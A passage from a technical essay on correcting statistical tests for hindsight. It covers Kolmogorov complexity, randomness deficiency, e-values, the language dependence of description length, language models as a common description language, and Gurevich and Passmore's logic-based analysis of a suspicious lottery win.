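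The pattern in the 1,000 bits, where every third bit alternates, has probability 2⁻³³². If we allow 100 bits for its description, the effective p-value is 2⁻²³², about 10⁻⁷⁰. The 100 bits are only a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. The phrase "every third bit alternates" has 26 characters, and choosing each from the 26 letters and a space takes about 124 bits in total, which gives an effective p-value of 2⁻²⁰⁸. Even a description of 165 bits would leave it below 10⁻⁵⁰, Borel's threshold on the cosmic scale. With only 30 tosses, the same pattern would have had probability 2⁻⁹, and after a penalty of 100 bits it would be no evidence against randomness.

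An investigator can use the formula without knowing C(A) exactly. Any description of an event is at least as long as the shortest one, so if she misses the shortest, she makes her penalty too large and errs in favour of chance. This matters because no algorithm computes C(A). If one did, a short program could go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's calculated complexity.

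She cannot clear the null hypothesis in the same way, because she can rarely show that no short description exists. Shen gives the example of a million coin tosses. The resulting string almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but by his rough estimate, the usual axioms of set theory are too weak to prove this of any particular string.

### Betting on every pattern in advance

The effective p-value as stated is slightly too small. If the investigator sets a limit of k bits before the trial, the counting theorem is enough. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ events have descriptions within that limit, so if each has probability at most ε, the chance that any of them happens is below 2ᵏ⁺¹ε. But usually she sets no limit. She finds a pattern and corrects for its length, whatever that turns out to be, so she is in effect running a separate test for each possible length. Suppose she rejects the null hypothesis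 when the effective p-value is at most δ. There may be 2ʲ events with complexity j, each with probability up to δ × 2⁻ʲ, which together can add δ to her risk of error. If m different lengths are possible, her risk may be as high as mδ.

For 1,000 tosses, the extra factor is too small to matter. Every event that can happen has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its effective p-value can be below 1 only if its complexity is below 1,000. At most 1,000 lengths therefore matter. This is less than 2¹⁰, so the result for the alternating bits rises from 2⁻²³² to at most 2⁻²²².

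In other trials the factor can be large enough to invalidate the test. Leonid Levin gave an example in a letter to Kolmogorov, which Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, dates to between August 1970 and January 1971. A random device chooses a length between 1 and 2¹⁰⁰, with equal probabilities, and somebody then tosses a fair coin that many times. A particular string of length n has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its complexity is at most about n, because a program can print it verbatim. So whatever string comes up, its effective p-value is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and an investigator who trusted the formula would always reject a true hypothesis. The missing factor is 2¹⁰⁰, the number of lengths. Levin concludes in the letter, which appears in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), that plain complexity cannot define randomness exactly even for finite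 sets.

The remedy is *prefix complexity*, written K(A), which allows only programs that mark their own end, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. If we feed coin tosses to a computer that accepts only such programs, the tosses begin with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. They cannot begin with two different valid programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The weights 2^−K(A), added over all events A, therefore also come to at most 1.

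With these weights we can show that the corrected formula is exact. Before the trial, a gambler divides a dollar among all the events, placing 2^−K(A) dollars on each event A at fair odds. She need not foresee which pattern will appear, because she has bet on all of them. If A happens, her bet on it alone returns

2^−K(A) ÷ Pr[A]

dollars, which is 1 divided by the effective p-value, now calculated with K in place of C. Since the odds are fair and she staked at most a dollar, her expected return is at most a dollar. By Markov's inequality, the probability that she collects 1/δ dollars or more is then at most δ. So the probability that any event with an effective p-value of δ or less will happen is at most δ. The proof covers all events together, including the one that an investigator picks after long study of the outcome.

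Descriptions that mark their own end are somewhat longer. Shen shows one way to make them, which is to write the description's length in binary with every digit doubled, then 01, then the description itself. For a 100-bit description, the length is 1100100 in binary, so this adds 16 bits. The alternating bits then have an effective p-value of about 2⁻²¹⁶.

### Randomness deficiency

The same calculation works for a single outcome. Suppose x is the result of n tosses. The investigator knows n, so she should measure x by its *conditional complexity* C(x|n), the length of the shortest program that produces x given n as input. The probability of x is 2⁻ⁿ, so its effective p-value is 2 to the power −(n − C(x|n)). The number n − C(x|n), called the *randomness deficiency* of x, is how many bits shorter than usual its shortest description is.

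By the counting theorem, fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a deficiency greater than k. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* uses this bound to compare deficiencies with ordinary significance levels. The 0.05 level corresponds to 4.3 bits, the 0.01 level to 6.6 bits, and the threshold for a discovery in particle physics, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, to 21.7 bits. A string of 1,000 zeros has a deficiency of nearly 1,000 bits.

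For the string in which every third bit alternates, the deficiency is about 332 even if the rest is irregular, because a program can generate the alternating bits and list the others. More generally, if x belongs to a small set that is easy to describe, we can describe x by naming the set and giving x's position in it. Apart from small terms, the deficiency of x is then at least the set's improbability in bits minus the length of the set's description. So an investigator who measures the outcome's deficiency will also detect anything she would have found by searching for a simple event.

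Randomness deficiency is also as sensitive as any other test a computer can carry out, up to a constant. Shen states this result for any function d that assigns a number to each string and meets two requirements. First, a program must be able to approximate d(x) from below, so that it eventually finds every peculiarity that d measures, even if it can never confirm that it has found them all. Second, the fraction of n-bit strings with d(x) > k must be no greater than about 2⁻ᵏ, which limits how many strings can count as peculiar.

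To prove this, suppose d(x) > k for some string x of length n. A program given n and k can list the n-bit strings for which d exceeds k as it finds them. There are at most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them, so the position of x in the list takes about n − k bits. If we write the position with a number of bits fixed by n − k, the program can compute k from n and that number. Therefore C(x|n) is at most n − k plus a constant, and the randomness deficiency of x is at least k minus the constant.

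This covers the count of heads, the chi-square test and every other programmable test, including those nobody has thought of. But the constant limits the theorem's practical use. The p-value of about 1 in 6,000 for 560 heads in 1,000 tosses corresponds to only 12.5 bits, and the constant could easily be larger. For such moderate evidence, a test chosen in advance is much better than the universal one.

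### File compressors as tests

Nobody can calculate C(x), but any file compressor gives an upper limit on it. Shen points out that each compressor is itself a randomness test. Suppose a program shortens a file of N bytes by at least 12 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256ᴺ⁻¹² possible compressed files of N − 12 bytes, and the shorter ones add less than half a per cent. Each decompresses to only one original, so the fraction of all N-byte files that the program can shorten this much is at most about 256⁻¹² = 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹.

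An investigator who tries many compressors and reports the best result has to apply the Bonferroni correction. If she tries 10,000 compressors, the probability that at least one of them saves 12 bytes on a random file is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵. The correction is easy here because the compressors existed before the file did. Someone who has seen the file could write a new compressor that contains the entire file and outputs a single byte in its place. She would then have to correct for every compressor of the same length or shorter, and because hers contains the file, the correction would cancel the saving.

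Shen describes an experiment that anyone can repeat by tossing a coin a million times, storing the results as a file, and compressing it with the common program gzip. He predicts that the file will never shrink by more than 1 per cent, however often this is done, because fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such files can shrink that much. He thinks this prediction deserves to be called a law of nature.

When a compressor fails to shorten a file, however, we learn much less. Cryptographers use programs called pseudorandom generators, which expand a seed of perhaps 1,000 bits into a string of 10 billion. If certain widely believed assumptions are correct, no fast test can distinguish that string from coin tosses. The string's randomness deficiency is close to 10 billion bits, because the seed and the program describe it completely, but gzip would almost certainly fail to shorten it.

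### Choosing the significance level afterwards

Hindsight can also influence the significance threshold. An investigator who planned to test at the 0.05 level and gets a p-value of 0.002 may want to report rejecting the null hypothesis at the 0.002 level. Grünwald (2022) shows with a simple calculation in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* why this is unsafe.

Suppose that a false rejection leads to a mild action with a loss of 20 units, a drastic one with a loss of 100, or an extreme one with a loss of 500. The investigator wants her average loss to be at most 1 unit when the null hypothesis is true. If only one action were available, she could achieve this by acting when the p-value was at most 1/20, 1/100 or 1/500 respectively. But suppose all three are available, and she takes the most extreme action that her p-value permits. If the null hypothesis is true, she takes the mild action with probability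 0.04, the drastic one with probability 0.008 and the extreme one with probability 0.002. Her average loss is then 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 units, and it can grow without limit as more actions become available.

She can avoid this problem by using an *e-value*, a number S calculated from the outcome that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. A large S counts against the hypothesis. If she takes the most extreme action whose loss is at most S, her average loss under the null hypothesis is at most 1, because the average of S is. This holds for any number of actions, even if somebody listed them after seeing the data, as long as the formula for S was fixed beforehand.

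The gambler's return in the earlier proof is an e-value because its expected value is at most a dollar. So an investigator who calculates an effective p-value with prefix complexity may treat it as a significance level she had chosen in advance. This protects her against hindsight in choosing both the pattern and the threshold.

Algorithmic information theory had a version of this distinction long before e-values became popular in statistics. Levin introduced universal e-values and Péter Gács simplified them, according to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, although neither used the term. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) defines a test as a function t whose large values indicate that an outcome is not random. A test is *probability-bounded* if, for every c, the probability that t exceeds c is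 at most 1/c. It is *expectation-bounded* if the expected value of t is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, every expectation-bounded test is also probability-bounded. The converse is false, since the reciprocal of an ordinary p-value is probability-bounded but can have an infinite expected value.

The two kinds of test correspond to the two kinds of complexity. As Vovk explains, on a logarithmic scale the randomness deficiency n − C(x|n) is a universal p-value and n − K(x|n) is a universal e-value. The second is an e-value because the average of 2 to the power n − K(x|n) over all 2ⁿ equally probable strings is the sum of the weights 2^−K(x|n), which is at most 1. The two measures are close. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if the expectation-bounded deficiency is d bits, the probability-bounded one is greater by at most about 2 log₂ d, or about 16 bits when d is 300.

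*Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Wang and Ramdas with the first proof that e-values control errors when the data influence the significance level, and Nick Koning with the converse, that every p-value with this protection is the reciprocal of an e-value. Both results assume a definition of validity based on the probability of a false rejection divided by the level. For a fixed level, this ratio must be at most 1. When the data influence the level, the ratio must be at most 1 only on average.

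Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, observes that earlier arguments for this definition were heuristic, and proves that it is the only one that satisfies three axioms. The first is that validity depends only on how often each decision is reported. The second is that the definition agrees with classical testing when the level is fixed. The third is that choosing at random between procedures, without regard to the data, is valid if all the procedures are valid and invalid if all are invalid.

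When Koning applies parallel axioms to p-values and e-values, p-values violate the third. Suppose one p-value is spread evenly over the numbers below 0.01 and above 0.51, and another is spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.51. Neither is valid, because the first falls below 0.01 with probability 0.02 and the second falls below 0.05 with probability 0.08. But if a fair coin toss decides which of them to report, the reported number is a valid p-value. Statisticians who don't mind this have no reason to accept the axiom, and some have used a different definition, which requires the overall probability of a false rejection to be no greater than the average reported level.

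### A universal Cournot principle

So far, a null hypothesis has always supplied the probabilities. In *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, Vovk considers doing without one. The *universal measure* gives each object x a weight of roughly 2^−K(x), so simple objects get much more weight than complex ones. Under Vovk's "universal Cournot principle", we should not expect a single outcome of any physical process to fall in an event of small universal measure that somebody specified beforehand. He calls the interpretation he builds on this principle "very speculative", and notes that Levin and Vladimir V'yugin had used variants of the principle.

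Vovk uses the principle to interpret a theorem. An object is *probabilistically random* if it is a typical member of some finite set that is much simpler to describe than the object itself. He proves that highly complex objects that lack this property have a very small universal measure. If we accept the principle, we should expect every complex object produced by a physical process to look like a random draw from some simple set, and so to be consistent with some reasonably simple null hypothesis.

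Taken literally, the principle seems too strong. Someone can write down 1,000 irregular bits and then have a printer reproduce them. The printer is a physical process, the event was specified beforehand, and its universal measure is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, yet nobody would be surprised. To exclude such cases, we would have to measure the complexity of the printout relative to what was already written down. Vovk's principle still requires advance specification, so it doesn't directly help with patterns people notice afterwards.

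### Predictions, repetitions and background knowledge

The effective p-value needs the same adjustment. Suppose somebody predicts 1,000 irregular bits and the coin then produces exactly those bits. A program that produces them without any input takes about 1,000 bits, so the effective p-value is about 1, despite overwhelming evidence against chance. Bauwens and colleagues therefore say that predicting an event should reduce its complexity. We can do this with the conditional complexity C(A|y), the length of the shortest program that produces A when given y, a record of what was available before the trial. If y includes the prediction, the program need only copy it, and the effective p-value falls to nearly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

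The correction remains valid because the counting theorem still holds. Once y is fixed, each description produces at most one event, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ events have descriptions of at most k bits relative to y. The same reasoning applies when the coin repeats last year's sequence. An investigator who found the match by searching 10¹⁸ old sequences needs only about 60 bits to specify which one she means.

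Conditional complexity also gives a sensible answer for the 1,048,576 people who each wrote down a different sequence of 20 tosses. A newspaper that has all their predictions can describe the successful one by giving the number of the person who made it. This takes about 20 bits because there are 2²⁰ people, and those bits cancel the probability of 2⁻²⁰. The successful observer, who knows only her own prediction, needs almost no bits to describe it and gets an effective p-value of about one in a million. Shen's puzzle about her complaint remains, but as a question about which record y should contain.

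The correction fails if the outcome has influenced the background information y. Any outcome has a very short description relative to a record that already contains it. Complexity corrects for an investigator's freedom to choose among descriptions, but not for background information assembled by someone who knew the result, so she has to establish separately that y is independent of the trial.

Bauwens and colleagues suggest that large language models might one day be used to measure complexity. The probability such a model assigns to a text x would play roughly the role of 2^−C(x), and its training data would be a record of past human experience. They consider the idea close to science fiction, since people would first have to agree on a model and its training data. That data would also have to predate the trial.

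The lottery shows how much can depend on the background. Donna's win had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2⁻²¹·⁷. The words "organiser's wife wins" take about 100 bits if we spell them out, and with that penalty her win would be no evidence against the draw. The effective p-value stays below 0.05 only if the penalty is at most 17 bits, which is enough to single out one event from about 130,000. Her accusers would therefore have a case if her win appeared on a list of fewer than 130,000 ways a lottery can look rigged, drawn up without regard to the result.

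## Whose language decides what is simple

The number of bits Donna's accusers need to describe her win depends on their language. In Kolmogorov's theory, the *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal programming languages, there is a constant k such that the complexities of any string in the two languages differ by at most k bits. Each language can run the other's programs through an interpreter, so k need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

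The theorem doesn't specify how large k is or which language to use. Shen concedes that, strictly speaking, we therefore cannot say that one particular event is simpler than another. Bauwens and colleagues point out that even whether a complexity is odd or even depends on the language, since some universal languages give every string an even complexity and others an odd one.

### A constant in the exponent

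The constant hardly matters in theorems about very long strings, but complexity is an exponent in the effective p-value. If one language takes k more bits than another to describe an event, using it multiplies the effective p-value by 2ᵏ.

Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily. He expected the complexities given by reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is a small enough difference when measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin replied in 1977 that when complexity appears in an exponent, only a difference of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. He designed a language that he thought would come within a few hundred bits of other natural ones, and perhaps within several tens. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used it since.

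Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, presented very compact interpreters for two minimal languages. His universal combinator, which can run any program in one of them, takes only 425 bits. But his limit on how much longer a description of two strings together can be than separate descriptions of each includes a constant of 1,876 bits. The constants are larger for ordinary programming languages. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

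| Figure | Bits | Factor in the effective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's hope, taken as 30 bits | 30 | 10⁹ |
| Kolmogorov's expectation, taken as 300 bits | 300 | 10⁹⁰ |
| Tromp's universal combinator | 425 | 10¹²⁸ |
| Tromp's constant for pairs of strings | 1,876 | 10⁵⁶⁵ |
| Interpreters of ordinary languages | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ to 10³⁰¹⁰³ |

If a coin lands tails a million times in a row, we can reject the null hypothesis whichever of these figures we use, because even a penalty of 100,000 bits leaves about 900,000 bits of evidence against it. But 1,000 tosses can supply at most 1,000 bits, and a constant of 1,876 bits could cancel all of them. Every language in practical use has a short program that prints 1,000 zeros, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee one.

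The constant does not make the test invalid. The counting theorem holds in every language, so an investigator who fixes her language before the trial will rarely reject a true null hypothesis, however odd the language is. Her choice only affects which outcomes she can recognise as suspicious. She loses this protection against false rejections if she chooses the language after seeing the outcome.

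An investigator who could choose the computer after seeing the results could reject any coin as unfair. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a construction that would let her do this. It starts with a million random bits and a sensible universal computer, and defines a second computer that prints those bits when given the input 0. If the input begins with 1, the second computer passes the rest to the first. The second computer is therefore also universal, and its programs need to be only one bit longer than the first's, but it gives the million random bits a one-bit description.

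Müller tried to find a principled reason to discount the second computer. It can imitate the first using one bit, while the first needs the full million bits to imitate the second. So he considered a random walk among universal computers that imitate one another, hoping that it would spend most of its time at the natural ones. But he proved that the walk never settles into a stable distribution over all universal computers. He attributes this to our freedom to rename things. A physicist who encodes the state of a gas can list the positions or the velocities first, and nothing in the theory favors either order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will fail.

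*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) is more optimistic, and looks for a set of "natural" programming languages that agree closely with one another. A universal machine would be unnatural, for example, if it were built to produce a string of n zeros far less often than any other string of length n, so that the zeros counted as the most complex. The invariance theorem limits such constructions. A machine can treat 1,000 zeros this way only if translating programs from an ordinary language into its own takes nearly 1,000 bits.

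An investigator doesn't have to settle what "natural" means if she corrects for the number of languages she tries. If she tries 1,000 languages that all existed before the trial, the Bonferroni correction subtracts ten bits from her evidence against chance. Müller's second computer could have been on a list drawn up before the tosses only if somebody had guessed a million bits correctly.

### Forty-one tosses in English

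The choice of language matters most in short trials, such as Gurevich and Passmore's example of 41 tosses in which all but the last come up heads. The outcome can supply at most 41 bits of evidence, but their 41-character phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" takes about 195 bits to encode, at about 4.75 bits for each letter or space. The effective p-value is then 2¹⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. Since anything above 1 is no evidence, this naive correction dismisses a result that would make almost anyone suspicious. An outcome described by the same phrase would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the trial had about 200 tosses or more.

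Suppose the investigator instead describes sequences by stating how many tails there are and then where they fall. There are 42 possible numbers of tails, and a single tail can fall in 41 places, so this description takes log₂(42 × 41), or about 11 bits. The effective p-value falls to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both codes are legitimate, and their results differ by a factor of about 3 × 10⁵⁵. Even if she thought of the second code only because she had seen a single tail, she could correct for 60 million alternative codes of the same kind before the p-value reached 0.05.

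Counting words instead of letters also makes the English phrase look simple. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models how people infer rules about numbers, and gives a rule of w words a prior weight proportional to e⁻ʷ. The phrase has nine words, so it would take about 13 bits and have an effective p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁹. However, these weights can't correct for hindsight, because a valid set of weights adds up to at most 1, and these add up to infinity over all possible phrases, even with a vocabulary of only three words. The model uses them only to compare rules that GPT-4 proposed after seeing the examples.

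### Hails and teads

Fitelson and Osherson (2015), in *Remarks on “Random Sequences”*, argue that the problem also affects standard statistical tests, which are not defined in terms of complexity. One is the runs test, which counts the unbroken stretches of heads or tails in a sequence. The sequence HHHHHTTTT has two runs, and the probability of two or fewer in nine tosses of a fair coin is 0.035. HTTHTHHHT has six, and the probability of six or more is 0.363. By this test, only the first sequence is evidence against a fair coin.

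They then introduce two new words, "hail" and "tead". At tosses 1, 4 and 9, a hail is a head and a tead is a tail. At all the other tosses, the meanings are swapped. If we write hails as h and teads as t, the verdicts are reversed.

| Heads and tails | Probability in the runs test | Hails and teads | Probability in the runs test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTHTHHHT | 0.363 | hhhhhtttt | 0.035 |
| HHHHHTTTT | 0.035 | htththhht | 0.363 |

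A similar pair of words, "schmails" and "schmeads", turns HTTHTHHHT into nine schmails. The probability of nine results of the same kind is 0.004, so changing the words can also reverse the result of a test that counts heads.

One objection is that hails and teads are artificial because their meaning depends on the position of the toss. Fitelson and Osherson answer that someone who grew up with hails and teads would find heads just as contrived, since they would define a head as a hail at tosses 1, 4 and 9 and a tead elsewhere. The null hypothesis doesn't favour either vocabulary, because heads and tails are independent and equally probable if and only if hails and teads are.

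The construction resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. Fitelson and Osherson say their puzzle is different. After the ninth toss every head is a tead, so both vocabularies lead to the same predictions about the next toss. They lead to different verdicts on the tosses already made. Unlike Goodman's, their switch of vocabulary also preserves a null hypothesis.

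They conclude that we should abandon these tests, along with any other attempt to judge a null hypothesis by how improbable the output is. In their view, we should ideally judge whether a device is random by inspecting its mechanism. They explain our suspicion of endless heads by the prior probability that a person is controlling the coin, an idea that is part of the Bayesian alternative.

Their construction doesn't justify this conclusion. Valid tests often disagree, even when they use the same vocabulary. In Fitelson and Osherson's example, HHHHHTTTT fails the runs test but passes the test that counts heads, since the probability of five or more heads in nine tosses is 0.5. They accept that each of these tests is consistent by itself. A runs test on hails and teads is one more test, and anyone who commits to it beforehand faces the usual risk of error.

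The evidence disappears if somebody chooses the words after seeing the tosses. There are 84 ways to pick three positions out of nine, so even if she considers only vocabularies of this type, the Bonferroni correction raises 0.035 to about 3. A native speaker of hails and teads would not need this correction, because her vocabulary existed before the tosses. This answers the symmetry objection without settling which words are more natural. We only need to know which words people were using before the outcome could influence them.

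Changing the vocabulary to make a regular sequence look irregular is harder in longer trials. To make 1,000 heads look irregular, the new vocabulary must swap heads and tails at an irregular set of positions, which takes about 1,000 bits to list. A vocabulary with a short definition changes the complexity of any sequence by only a small constant. With nine tosses, however, the definition is about as long as the outcome.

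*What Language Dependence Problem?* (2022) replies to a related argument in which Fitelson changes the language used to measure the accuracy of degrees of belief. It argues that his transformations are invalid under the theory he is criticising. That defence is harder to use here, because relabelling heads and tails leaves the null hypothesis unchanged.

### Descriptions nobody has found

Even after investigators agree on a universal language, no algorithm can calculate every string's complexity in that language, so they can only search for short programs. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a method that runs all possible programs in parallel and keeps the shortest one found so far that prints a given string. The length of that program is an upper bound that eventually reaches the true complexity, but nobody can tell in general when this has happened, because a shorter program may still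 be running.

Success in finding a short program is much easier to recognise, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the string. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) relies on this in a benchmark that has language models compress a sequence by writing a program that prints it. A working program is never a false positive, but if a model doesn't find one, a better model may still succeed.

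The clearest example of this asymmetry is pseudorandom generators whose output gzip cannot compress. Cryptographers' definition of such generators requires that, for any given fast test, the fraction of seeds whose output passes be very close to the fraction of all strings of the same length that pass. Shen explains that these generators depend on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

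Suppose a casino secretly replaces its coin with a pseudorandom generator. An inspector applies every fast test she knows and finds nothing wrong. Then an employee gives her the seed, which is such strong evidence against a fair coin that no reasonable choice of description language could cancel it. The inspector had made no mistake, but her tests could rule out only the patterns they could detect. Shen adds that the whole world might be like this. If simple laws govern it and a few thousand bits describe its initial state, every long series of coin tosses has a short description that we will never find.

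The output of a weaker generator can stop looking random when someone studies it with a better tool. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to predict the output of such generators with moduli up to 2³². At that size, the multiplier, the added constant, the starting number and the modulus take about 130 bits in all, so a short program can describe output of any length.

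### A language model as the common language

Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof for courts on any specific complexity function. They suggest that a large language model might be used instead, which would at least avoid the problem of computability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text x gives P(x), the probability of the whole text, and a compressor built on the model would encode x in −log₂ P(x) bits. In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) uses this number as a measure of complexity relative to the model. He shows that, for models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, it differs by less than two bits from the length of the shortest random input that forces the model to produce x.

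A language model would also supply background knowledge. Gurevich and Passmore object that a universal machine has no information about the lottery, so Donna's win is probably no simpler for it than a stranger's. Given an account of the lottery up to the draw, a language model would probably assign a higher probability to the organiser's wife being named next than to any particular stranger. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives the example of the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", from which a model can produce the list. He calculates the number of bits such a phrase takes from the probability the model assigns to it, so ordinary English takes much less than 4.75 bits per letter.

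Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate the ideal that Kolmogorov complexity represents. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't. The answer affects how many patterns a model could detect, but not whether a test based on it is valid. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) shows that if we fix any probability distribution beforehand, the probability it gives the outcome, divided by the outcome's probability under the null hypothesis, is an e-value. For n coin tosses and a null hypothesis that the coin is fair, the e-value is 2ⁿ × P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gives the sequence x. If a model gave 1,000 zeros a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, the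 e-value would be 2⁹⁵⁰. This would be overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, but not evidence that the model describes the coin correctly.

The investigators would have to agree on both the model and how to use it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the tokenizer, the separators, the formatting rules and the point at which long texts are cut off as parts of the public protocol. The investigators would also have to agree on the prompt, because it contains the background information. Anyone who tried 1,000 combinations of model and prompt and reported the best would have to count another ten bits against the result to account for that selection.

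*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) counts the model's own description as part of the total length of the compressed data, and seven billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits. An investigator can leave these bits out if developers finished the model before the trial, since it is then part of the language. If they trained it afterwards on data that included the outcome, it could resemble Müller's second computer. Suppose Rosencrantz publishes his 85 irregular tosses, and a later model memorises them and gives them a probability of 1/2 when asked for his results. The e-value is then 2⁸⁴, and it would have been as large for any other sequence he published. Pass describes the same effect when the prompt contains a random string.

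Nobody seems to have used a language model in this way to reject chance after the fact, though several projects come close. Hernández-Orallo uses small, frozen models to measure the difficulty of test questions, and Pass studies how much a prompt contributed to a result. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) uses a model's predictions to pick out surprising correlations in large data sets. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) studies how language models treat sequences of coin tosses, and scores a sequence's randomness by comparing its probability under a random and a non-random source. Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev came closest, using ordinary file compressors. According to Chugg and colleagues, Ryabko and Monarev found that programs like zip could substantially shorten the output of standard random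 number generators, and the number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value.

A fair test of the proposal would need a new draw and a model frozen before that draw. Well-known old disputes are unsuitable because current models have probably learned from accounts of them. Even the phrase about the 41 tosses may count as simple because the model was trained on Gurevich and Passmore's paper.

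## Describing the suspicious event in the terms of the case

Gurevich and Passmore want to use as little background as they can. For each case they build a very small language, with names only for the people and things relevant to the suspicion, and they describe the suspicious event in that language.

Gurevich and Passmore reject universal programming languages because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and because a universal machine has no information about wives, juries or political parties. Its programs describe strings, so a winner is easiest to describe when the ticket number has a short program. If Donna held ticket 4,718,306 and a stranger held ticket 7,777,777, the stranger's win would probably have the shorter description, although nobody would accuse John if the stranger won. Gurevich also lists a "lack of symmetry" among his criticisms of Kolmogorov complexity, presumably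 because of arbitrary differences like this one. Quisani suggests measuring complexity relative to a written account of the scenario. Gurevich and Passmore agree that this might work, but think that logic is simpler and more natural.

### Structures and definitions

Their language is first-order logic, the standard textbook logic. Its formulas are built from statements about individuals using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not", "if … then" (→), "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The formulas describe a *relational structure*, which consists of a set of elements, relations among them, and constants that name particular elements. The elements may belong to different *sorts*. In a simple structure for the lottery, the sorts are Person and Ticket, the relation Owns links each person to their tickets, and the constant John names the organiser.

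A set of elements is *definable* in a structure if some formula with one free variable is true of exactly the elements in that set. The *description complexity* of the set is the number of symbols in its shortest definition. Every relation, variable and constant counts as a single symbol, however long its name. For example, this formula defines the people who own just one ticket:

∃t₁(Owns(p, t₁) ∧ ∀t₂(Owns(p, t₂) → t₁ = t₂))

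In words, p owns some ticket t₁, and any ticket that p owns is t₁. The formula has 15 symbols, not counting brackets and commas. If we also allow the symbol ↔ for "if and only if", we can define the same set with 11 symbols: ∃t₁∀t₂(Owns(p, t₂) ↔ t₁ = t₂). So any one formula for a set gives only an upper limit on the set's description complexity, as a program does for Kolmogorov complexity.

No formula in this structure separates Donna from the other people who own three tickets. Quisani points this out, and Gurevich and Passmore respond by adding relations for close relatives and close friends.

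### The procedure

An investigator who has a trial, a null hypothesis and a suspicious outcome has three tasks. First, she decides what background information is relevant by finding out how such outcomes come about. She can draw on history, since some lottery organisers have cheated before, and Gurevich adds that some clerks are too partisan. Second, she represents the trial and the background as a relational structure, which Gurevich and Passmore call a logic model. She can reuse a model that has worked well in similar cases, and otherwise she should build the most "natural and frugal" one she can. Third, she proposes a focal event that is negligible under the null hypothesis, has a short definition in the model, and contains the suspicious outcomes. If this event has happened, she invokes the bridge principle and rejects the null hypothesis.

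The model has to be simple because a detailed one would give short definitions to too many events. Suppose the lottery model recorded 22 yes-or-no facts about each player, such as whether they are left-handed. There are 4,194,304 possible combinations of answers, enough to give each of the 4,000,000 players a different one. The investigator could then single out any winner, including one with no connection to John.

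### A winner from John's circle

The final lottery model has one sort, containing John and everyone who bought a ticket. Apart from equality, its vocabulary consists of the constant John and two properties, being a close relative of John's and being a close friend of his. The relevant background is that John is a family man with a few close friends he has known for a long time. The focal event is that the winner x belongs to this circle:

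CloseRelativeOfJohn(x) ∨ CloseFriendOfJohn(x)

The definition has only five symbols. Gurevich and Passmore don't calculate the event's probability, which depends on how many tickets the circle bought. If we assume 60 tickets, or about 24 people with the average of two and a half each, the probability is 6 in a million, which is 20 times Donna's own chance of winning. Borel's limit of one in a million for human affairs lies between these two probabilities, so whether her win counts as negligible could depend on which event we choose.

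The larger event is still the better choice, because the media would have accused John just as readily if his brother had won. Quisani asks whether a focal event should include every outcome at least as suspicious as the actual one, as a p-value does. Gurevich and Passmore answer that their focal events do include other suspicious outcomes. The investigator usually has to include them, because no formula picks out Donna alone unless she is the only close relative or the only close friend in the model. Nor does any formula separate one stranger from another.

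Quisani also wonders whether one of these strangers might be John's secret lover. Gurevich and Passmore concede that the background may be incomplete, but they want the model to reflect only what the investigator has judged relevant. If a journalist looked into a stranger's life after she won, found an affair and added it to the model, that would bring hindsight back in.

### Seven jurors from one Facebook group

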